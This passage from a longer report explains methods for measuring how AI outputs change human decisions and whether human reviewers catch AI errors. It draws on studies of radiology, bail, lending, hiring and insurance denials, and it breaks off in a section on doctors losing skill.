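In a second design, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI output and can revise that decision afterwards. With both decisions recorded for each case, an analyst can count the changes in each direction instead of calculating limits on how many there were.

In the most thorough example, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. An AI tool estimated the probability of each of several conditions. The radiologists entered their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

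The researchers ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read some patients' X-rays with AI and different patients' X-rays without it.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then read the same ones again with it.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays both with and without AI, in varying order and at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget what they had seen.

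When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, or roughly 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average accuracy didn't improve, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and these effects canceled out.

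A radiologist's probability estimate can shift without changing the decision. A radiologist who moves from 30% to 26% will usually make the same recommendation, while one who moves from 52% to 48% may not. Influence here means the share of follow-up recommendations that changed, which the 18.3% figure doesn't measure.

People are inconsistent, so they sometimes change a decision on a second look even without seeing an AI output. Suppose radiologists who read the same X-rays twice without any AI change their recommendation in 8% of cases, and those who see the AI's prediction before the second reading change it in 13%. It would be wrong to attribute all 13% to the AI. Studies that count changed decisions therefore need a comparison group that decides twice without the output, and those that lack one will tend to exaggerate the AI's influence.

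An error in the other direction is also possible. People may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just written down, and forming an opinion first differs from ordinary work, where the AI's output is often on the screen from the start. The two-week gap reduces this problem and seems to have worked. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

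For most institutions, the cheapest way to start would be to record decisions before and after staff see the AI output. A lender could ask its officers to enter a provisional decision on a random 5% of files before the score appears. Officers would soon learn that these provisional decisions have no consequences, so the lender would need to make a random subset of them final.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

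Many tools turn a score into a label or recommendation at a fixed cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are almost alike, but the reviewer sees different outputs for the two groups. If decisions jump at the cutoff, the output is probably the reason. Researchers can check for this jump using only records from systems already in use, without running an experiment.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. The state's tool gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 based on 12 questions. Judges saw only whether the defendant was labeled low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high risk (14–24). In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges now received a recommendation for leniency for a defendant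 with 13 points but not for one with 14.

Simply comparing the two would be misleading, because the label also changes from moderate to high at 14 points. Albright's solution was to subtract the gap that already existed before the law. Suppose judges had set no money bail for 20% of defendants with 13 points and 15% of those with 14, and that after the law the figures were 30% and 15%. The gap grew from 5 points to 15, so the recommendation accounts for 10. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

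The law also ordered judges to consider the risk labels, which some had been ignoring, and this complicated the estimate. To measure how often judges had used the labels before the law, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges had apparently used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff.

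The 30–40% rise is relative, so it is not the share of decisions that changed. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases. If the rate had been the same for defendants near the cutoff, this rise would mean that the recommendation changed about 10 to 13 decisions in every 100. Their rate was probably lower because their scores were close to high risk, so the recommendation probably changed fewer decisions than that.

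Here the average effect is probably close to influence, because a recommendation for leniency is unlikely to make a judge harsher. But the result applies only to people near the cutoff, and it measures the effect of adding a recommendation to a risk label, not of using the whole tool compared with no tool.

In Albright's explanation, a recommendation protects judges because they can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. On this view, an output's influence depends on how an institution presents it as well as on the model behind it. The same software could influence decisions quite differently in two courts if one displays a percentage and the other displays "release".

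The cutoff can also be a date. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compares defendants booked just before and just after a risk score came into use. Release without a financial bond increased and detention before trial fell, apparently mainly among poor defendants. This comparison measures the effect of the whole tool, but anything else that changed on the same date would distort the result.

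An earlier brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, published by the American Constitution Society (2018), reported that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, even though they recommended less incarceration for many defendants. This finding and the previous one can both be true because they concern different outcomes. Some defendants who avoided money bail because of the recommendation would have paid it and gone home anyway, so the change in their bail decisions didn't affect the jail population. The brief also found very large differences in how closely individual judges followed the recommendations, which can't be seen in a statewide average.

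Virginia used its tool in sentencing for serious crimes, and judges responded to it. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, so a measurement taken in a tool's first year may be out of date a few years later. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) reports no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety. Virginia is therefore a real example of the middle row in the table above, where many individual decisions change but the total barely does.

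### Lenders and the freedom to depart from a score

Loan decisions should be easier to study than court decisions, because lenders keep detailed records and constantly run experiments. Most existing experiments test what happens when staff get more freedom or encouragement to disagree with the software, which is slightly different from measuring how far the software changes their decisions.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with Credit2B, a company that supplies credit scores to firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. For each customer, a machine-learning model produced a score and a recommended credit limit. In November 2018 the researchers randomly chose about half of 428 lenders and gave them an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The other lenders still saw the recommendation as a fixed number.

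Over the following three months, the gap between actual lending and the recommended limit grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. So the fixed display had been keeping some lenders closer to the recommendation than they wanted to be. Because lenders raised some limits and reduced others, the slider didn't increase total lending, and a measure of the total alone would have missed the change.

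The experiment shows that screen design can change how closely people follow an output, which is useful to know when comparing two institutions with the same software. It doesn't measure influence as defined here. Both groups saw the machine's recommendation, so the results don't show what the lenders would have done without it.

More recent lending studies have similar gaps. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The experiment compared two ways of using the AI. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a company's loan records to estimate how much loan officers add to profits beyond the AI's recommendations. It found that officers add more when a decision draws on "soft" information,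 which is hard to put into a database. It didn't measure how far the AI changes the officers' decisions. A lender could estimate both the officers' contribution and the AI's influence if it hid the recommendation for a small random sample of applications.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

The court studies all involve fairly simple point-scoring tools, mostly from the 2010s. An experiment at the University of Washington is closer to current hiring software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people, recruited online, to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes per round to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate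 had to favor one group by two to one.

The first round had no AI advice. In the other three, participants saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. To set the moderate bias, the researchers tested three language models that match résumés to job descriptions and copied how often the models preferred white candidates. After exclusions for inattention and an error in the recommendations, 1,526 rounds remained.

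For high-paid jobs, participants favored the white candidates 49% of the time without advice. This rose to 75% when the AI's advice was moderately biased toward white candidates and to 90% when it recommended only white candidates. When the advice was biased against white candidates, the figures were 25% and 9%.

These shifts are large enough to make the limits on influence informative. The rise from 49.3% to 90.4% means that one-sided advice changed at least 41% of choices and at most 60%. With neutral advice, the share went from 49.3% to 48.8%, so the advice could have changed anywhere from 0.5% to 98% of choices. The averages therefore can't establish that neutral advice had no effect. Neutral advice recommended one particular white candidate and one particular candidate from the other group. A participant who swapped one white candidate for another because of it would have changed two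 people's prospects without affecting the measured result.

Several features of the experiment make the 41% an unreliable estimate for real employers. The candidates were equally qualified by design, so participants had little else to go on, and AI outputs influence decisions most when a case is close. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and their choices had no real consequences. Participants always completed the round without advice first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain a shift of 41 points.

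The most useful result for measurement is that participants who rated the recommendations as poor quality were still 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. If an employer asked recruiters whether the software affects their choices, they would probably answer sincerely, but some would be badly wrong.

Language models also produce outputs that contain no recommendation, such as a two-page summary of a medical file. The definition of influence still applies, since a hospital can compare decisions made with the summary to decisions made from the full file. But the method that narrowed the range in Dane County can't be used, because it depends on whether decisions agree with a recommendation. A summary can also influence a reader by what it leaves out, which makes it harder to say when its influence begins.

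### When the output changes the evidence

All the designs so far compare decisions made with the AI output to decisions made without it. This comparison works badly if the output has already changed what is in the file.

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 1,000 claims, and its software flags 100 as possible fraud. Caseworkers ask these claimants for extra documents. Thirty don't send them in time, and the agency refuses their claims. It refuses another ten because the official who makes the final decision distrusts flagged claims. Without the software, the agency would have approved all 40, so the software's influence is 4% of the 1,000 decisions.

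Suppose the agency tests its software by hiding the flag from the official at the last step. The official approves the ten claims but still refuses the 30 with missing documents, because the file contains requests for documents but no replies. The measured influence is therefore 1%. The agency could truthfully say that the official never saw the flag in those 30 cases.

Let E(1) be the evidence staff collect when they have the output from the start, and E(0) the evidence they collect without it. Measuring influence means comparing the decision based on the output and E(1) with the decision based on E(0) alone. Hiding the output only at the end leaves E(1) in both decisions, so the comparison misses any change the output caused through the evidence. Recording the official's decision before and after showing the flag has the same flaw, because the "before" decision already rests on E(1).

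The same would have happened at NaviHealth, where the prediction determined when the review took place. Hiding the prediction from the physician on the final day would have been too late to change the timing.

None of the experiments above fully tests this. The radiologists worked from old records and couldn't order another scan. This may be a serious omission, because Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists the patient's clinical history made their readings 4% more accurate, while giving them the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average. If a prediction leads a doctor to order a test or skip one, that choice could affect the diagnosis more than the prediction itself does.

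The solution is to randomize earlier, before anyone who handles the case can see the output. In the benefits example, the agency would switch off the flag for a random half of claims on the day they arrive. It should also record which documents caseworkers request in each half, since a difference there would show how the software affects decisions. Comparing cases just above and below a score cutoff can also work, if the score determines from the start whether staff see a flag. The measured effect then includes anything staff do differently afterward.

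Early randomization is harder to run because caseworkers talk to each other and develop habits. Someone who handles flagged claims all morning may start asking everyone for extra documents in the afternoon. Assigning whole teams or offices avoids most of this problem, much as the trial of the CONCERN warning system compared whole hospital units. But the estimates are less precise, because an agency with 20 offices has 20 units to compare rather than thousands of claims. It may be unable to detect an influence of 4%.

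Even with an early lottery, researchers must decide what "without the output" means. The average lender in the Credit2B experiment had more than 7,000 borrowers and had outsourced part of the work of checking them to the scoring company. If such a lender lost the score tomorrow, it would have less information for its decisions than if it had never bought the service and had kept its own credit analysts. Researchers can measure the score's influence by hiding it for a week, which shows how today's weakened staff decide without it, or by comparing the lender with similar firms that never adopted the score, which are a different kind of organization. Both methods are legitimate but can give very different results, so researchers should state which one they used when they publish a figure for influence.

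## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A flawed AI output does little harm if a human reviewer notices the flaw. Hospitals, insurers and courts often point to such reviewers when asked about the risks of their software. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the AI is not enough to show whether they catch its errors.

### Good and bad reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Each case has only two possible answers, such as approve or refuse, so overriding a correct output always produces a wrong decision. Three people review the outputs. Anna overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones, Ben overrides 50 at random, and Clara accepts everything. Since 5% of the outputs are wrong, Ben corrects 2.5 errors on average and turns 47.5 correct decisions into wrong ones.

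| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of AI errors corrected | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly rejected | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 | 0 | 95 | 50 |

Anna and Ben override the AI at the same rate, but Anna removes every error and Ben nearly doubles the number of errors. Their employer would be better off with Clara than with Ben.

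The second and third rows of the table are better measures of a reviewer. Call the share of AI errors corrected c, the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected f, and the AI's own error rate e. When there are two possible answers,

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

An institution can't work out c or f from the override rate alone, or even from the override rate and the AI's error rate together.

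Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. With an error rate of 5%, c has to be more than 19 times f. In 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct outputs would fix 30 wrong decisions and make 38 correct ones wrong. The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, and with an error rate of 1%, c has to be more than 99 times f.

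This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If missing a case of sepsis does ten times as much harm as ordering an unnecessary blood test, a hospital may accept 38 unnecessary tests to catch 30 cases.

When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong answer. This should count as an override but not as a corrected error.

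### Weight of advice

Many AI outputs are numbers, and reviewers often settle on a figure somewhere between their own estimate and the AI's. Psychologists describe how far they move with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a physician expects a patient to need 24 more days in a nursing home. The software predicts 16, and the physician settles on 18. The weight of advice is (18 − 24) ÷ (16 − 24), or 0.75, meaning the physician moved three-quarters of the way to the prediction. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if the reviewer adopts it.

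The ratio is undefined when the reviewer's first estimate equals the AI's prediction, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a physician who first estimates 17 days, sees a prediction of 16 and ends at 15 has a weight of advice of 2. Averages can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 could mean that all reviewers move halfway toward the advice or that half adopt it and half ignore it.

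If the software predicts better than the physician, the physician should move most of the way toward its prediction, so a high weight of advice isn't bad in itself. An insurer should calculate the weight separately for good and bad predictions, and would want it to be high for the good ones and low for the bad ones. A physician with a weight of 0.75 in both groups isn't telling good predictions from bad ones.

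### Planting errors in the caseload

Calculating c and f requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is often difficult. A lender, for example, eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. An institution can avoid this problem by creating the errors itself.

The institution starts with closed cases in which experts agree on the right answer. It replaces some of the AI's outputs with plausible wrong ones and mixes these cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. The share of these errors that reviewers correct estimates c. To estimate f, the institution mixes in closed cases with correct outputs in the same way. It has to stop the test decisions before they reach a real patient or applicant, and it has to make the errors realistic, since a reviewer who spots a projected stay of 300 days may not notice a projection of 16 days that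 should have been 24.

Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If a department's reviewers together catch 140 of 200, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The larger test gives a useful estimate for the department as a whole, but still not for each reviewer.

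*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
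|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion for those 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. Applying the percentages in the table to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. Even the best group was only about one percentage point more accurate than the software, which the researchers had deliberately made to perform poorly.

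Radiologists also misread some mammograms without AI, so deference doesn't explain every miss. The 30% error rate was artificially high, and reviewers may be more alert when errors are that common than when they are rare. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that staff may stop seeing mistakes when a model is right most of the time. An institution that wants to know how its reviewers normally perform should therefore plant errors at a low rate, even though the test will take longer.

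### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, used the same method with a chatbot. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

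Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

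These averages cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the errors did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss in the three cases with errors was about 28 points. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without advice. Part of the gap is therefore help that the second group didn't receive, and the trial can't separate this from the harm done by the errors.

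*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

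That is encouraging, but the warnings also come from AI. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light stays green. A hospital using such a system would also need to test how often its staff catch errors when the light is wrong.

### An AI whose reliability falls

A model that works well when a hospital buys it can deteriorate later, for instance because the hospital changes its equipment. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized study, published in npj Digital Medicine on November 13, 2026, of whether physicians would notice such a decline. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers reduced its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the sound and the visual cues.

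The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% when the AI was right 90% of the time to about 58% when it was always wrong. At the start, they trusted the AI too little, since they would have done better by accepting all its answers. By the end, they trusted it too much. A physician could then be correct only by departing from the AI's answer, so they corrected about 58% of its errors and missed the rest.

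Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

Requiring one group of physicians to reach their own view before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is a popular proposal for reducing deference, and it seems sensible because people who have already thought about a case should be harder to mislead.

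The study had so few participants that some of the 13-point difference could be chance, so it is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The mismatched cues may also have made the physicians' first judgments less accurate, leaving few correct ones for the technique to protect. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems usually fail less abruptly. But a slow decline could be even harder to notice.

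A single physician would struggle to notice a decline in an AI's reliability. Over ten cases, a 90% reliable AI makes one error on average and a 60% reliable AI makes four, and the physician may not learn the right answers for weeks. The study proposes that organizations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions. Neely wants executives who cite human review as a safeguard to plant known errors and measure how many their reviewers catch. Monitoring can reveal that the AI has changed, and planted errors can show whether staff would catch its mistakes.

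### Overrides that make decisions worse

The experiments so far mostly concern people who accept AI output too readily. Two large studies of ordinary workplaces found that people rejected it too often, which is a strong argument against treating a high override rate as a sign of healthy oversight.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires after the companies introduced the test.

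Managers who made more exceptions hired people who quit or lost their jobs sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. This mattered to the companies because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The researchers could check output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that these managers were choosing people who would leave early but work faster.

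The study's weak point is its lack of data on job offers. A manager who offered the post to every green applicant, was turned down by all of them and then hired a yellow one appears to have overruled the test. The researchers ran further checks to limit this problem, but it applies to override counts in general, since a recorded departure from an AI output doesn't always mean that the person disagreed with it.

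In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where software predicted whether each defendant would miss a hearing or face a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. They compared each judge's results with what the software would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. A count of misconduct alone would have confused skill with leniency, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss hearings.

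The researchers also lacked some outcomes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges received cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Outcomes under lenient judges therefore indicate how defendants detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved if released. The researchers extrapolated from these outcomes and got similar results with several methods.

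On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made override decisions no better than random ones.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the software at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so even a very detailed breakdown of override rates wouldn't have shown which judges were skilled. They differed in how they used information the software didn't have. In the researchers' survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

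Both studies evaluate decisions by a single outcome, or nearly so. This may be unfair to a hiring manager who wanted a friendly team. It is less of a problem in the bail study, because the law there requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of review. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct rates barely changed. Someone who saw only the override rate might have concluded that the judges or the software had improved.

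Regulators should be wary of requiring a minimum override rate, because reviewers could meet it by overriding at random. The studies of hiring and bail suggest that some reviewers' overrides would be hardly better than random. An override rate of zero over thousands of decisions is still a reason to investigate, unless the AI is nearly perfect.

### How long reviewers take

Testing reviewers with planted errors requires an institution's cooperation, so outsiders usually rely on proxy indicators, which are easier to get and which they hope track the quality of review. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026), an analysis of automated denials, notes that override rates are generally not public. It suggests looking at the time per decision, whether reviewers approve cases in batches, whether managers set speed targets, and whether reviewers can see the information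 the software used.

The best-known figure for review time comes from an investigation of the American health insurer Cigna by ProPublica, a news organization, and The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PXDX system compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepts for it. The system flags mismatches, and company doctors sign the denials. Some people wouldn't call it AI because it works from a fixed list, but it does classify claims. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

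One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February of that year. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have spent an average of 9.5 seconds on each claim. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in groups without opening patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one manually would require many more doctors.

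Review time is mainly useful for identifying cases that nobody reviewed properly. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows that no individual medical review took place. The denials could still be right most of the time if the list behind them was well made. A long review time proves even less, because a doctor who spends ten minutes on a case may only be reading the AI's summary, or may have left the file open while doing something else.

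Average review times can also hide instant decisions. If a reviewer spends one second on each of 90 claims and ten minutes on each of 10 others, the average is about a minute. Insurers could instead report what share of denials took less time than a doctor needs to open and read a file. But if regulators attached penalties to that figure, some insurers would probably program the review screen to make reviewers wait before submitting a decision.

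### Reversals on appeal

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of Cigna's denials for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. If van Terheyden had given up after the first appeal, the statistics would have counted the denial as correct.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. When so few people appeal, the share of appeals that succeed is weak evidence about the rest of the denials.

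The widely repeated claim that nH Predict, NaviHealth's nursing-home tool, has a "90% error rate" is based only on denials that patients appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the claim to the families' lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

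If those figures are accurate, 200 of every 100,000 denials lead to an appeal and 180 of the appeals succeed. If appeals also always reach the right answer, at least 180 of the denials, or 0.18%, were wrong. The 99,800 denials that nobody appealed might all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

For private Medicare plans in general, Economy for Everyone reports that patients appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. The same calculation puts the share of wrong denials between 9.3% and 97.8%, a range only slightly narrower than the previous one.

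Narrowing these ranges would require knowing how the people who appeal differ from those who don't. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which raises the reversal rate. But the sickest patients may have the best cases and lack the energy for the paperwork, which lowers it. The rate might also fall if an insurer made appealing easier, because more people with doubtful cases would appeal, even if the original decisions were no better.

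Appeals also don't reveal wrong approvals, since a patient who gets treatment has no reason to appeal. Most rejected job applicants have no way to appeal.

A random sample would solve most of these problems. If independent doctors re-examined 400 randomly chosen denials, including ones that nobody appealed, and found that 30% were wrong, the true share would probably be between about 25% and 35%. If the sample also recorded what the AI had recommended, the insurer could see whether its reviewers had accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one, which reversal rates don't distinguish.

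The UnitedHealth case could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. The remaining dispute is mainly over contract terms. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the families argue that nH Predict made them instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records UnitedHealth's objection that this is a "faulty premise" and leaves the question for later in the case.

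The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce performance evaluations for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, and records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order covers some documents from as early as 2017, so that the families can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted nH Predict in 2019.

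Economy for Everyone reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing-home care rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, and describes the AI tool as a plausible but not established cause. Even if the tool caused the whole increase, the denial rate wouldn't show how many denials were wrong or how often physicians questioned a projection. Finding that out would require comparing each patient's projected discharge date, the coordinator's recommendation, the physician's decision and the medical notes. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

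### What an AI company can see

When staff consult a chatbot on their own, the hospital or court has no record of it, but the company that runs the chatbot usually does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. An automated tool rated the conversations without showing the researchers any user's raw text.

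The researchers looked for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe forms seemed to become more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

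Logs like these can show parts of a decision that no institution records, such as whether people ask for reasons, challenge an answer or simply ask what to do. In some conversations, users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner, apparently sent them with few changes and came back for more. A company could look for similar habits in medical or legal questions and check whether they become more common after it releases a new model.

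The logs rarely show what the user decided. The researchers measured the potential for harm mostly because people's values and actions often don't appear in a conversation. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis and then leaves the conversation may have followed the answer, checked it in a textbook or ignored it, and the log looks the same in all three cases. The log usually doesn't contain the correct diagnosis either, so the company can't tell whether there was an error to catch.

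User ratings are a poor substitute, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. The study also treats deference, which can be harmless or even sensible, separately, so its figure of one in 1,000 does not measure how often professionals accept wrong advice.

A hospital that provides its own chatbot could attach a case number to each conversation. It could compare the chatbot's answer with the doctor's decision and the patient's later diagnosis, and calculate c and f for real cases. The combined file would hold medical records and the questions doctors were unsure about, so the hospital would need strict rules about who could read it.

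## Whether institutions could still decide without AI

An institution's fallback capacity is the volume and quality of decisions it could still make if its AI system stopped. The share of AI errors that reviewers catch doesn't measure this, because it covers only work done while the system is running. How quickly staff can switch to a manual process also matters, because one that takes two days to set up is useless in a one-day outage.

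| What to measure | Indicator | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cases staff can process by hand per day | 1,000 loan applications |
| Quality | Accuracy without the tool | Share of manual decisions that a panel of experts agrees with |
| Time to recover | Hours until a manual process runs | Time from the failure to the first manual decision |

The number of cases staff can decide means little without a measure of quality, because they can usually decide more cases by deciding them less well. A loan officer who decides 20 files a day carefully could probably decide 60 by checking only income. A lender that says its staff can process 1,000 applications a day should also report how accurately they do it.

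### A three-day outage at a lender

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day, and its staff can handle 1,000 by hand. If the AI system fails, 9,000 applications pile up each day, so 27,000 are waiting after three days. The restored system handles 12,000 a day, but 10,000 of those are new applications. The backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a day and takes 13.5 days to clear. In general,

days to clear = days of outage × (daily applications − manual capacity) ÷ (restored capacity − daily applications)

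Spare capacity in the restored system can shorten the backlog more than extra staff can. Doubling manual capacity to 2,000 a day cuts the time needed to clear the backlog from 13.5 days to 12, while raising the restored system's capacity from 12,000 to 14,000 a day cuts it to 6.75. If the system could handle only 10,000 a day, the backlog would never clear unless staff kept working by hand.

The formula assumes that manual work starts at once. If staff need a full day to find the old forms and get permission to use them, the backlog reaches 28,000 and takes 14 days to clear.

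If the lender takes applications in order of arrival, no applicant waits more than 2.7 days, so the outage is less bad for them than the 13.5-day figure suggests. The same calculation doesn't work for a hospital's deterioration alerts, because a patient who is getting worse can't wait in a queue. For those alerts, volume means the share of patients nurses could monitor properly without the software, starting in the first hour.

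### Whether doctors lose the skill

Manual capacity also depends on whether staff can still do the work well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

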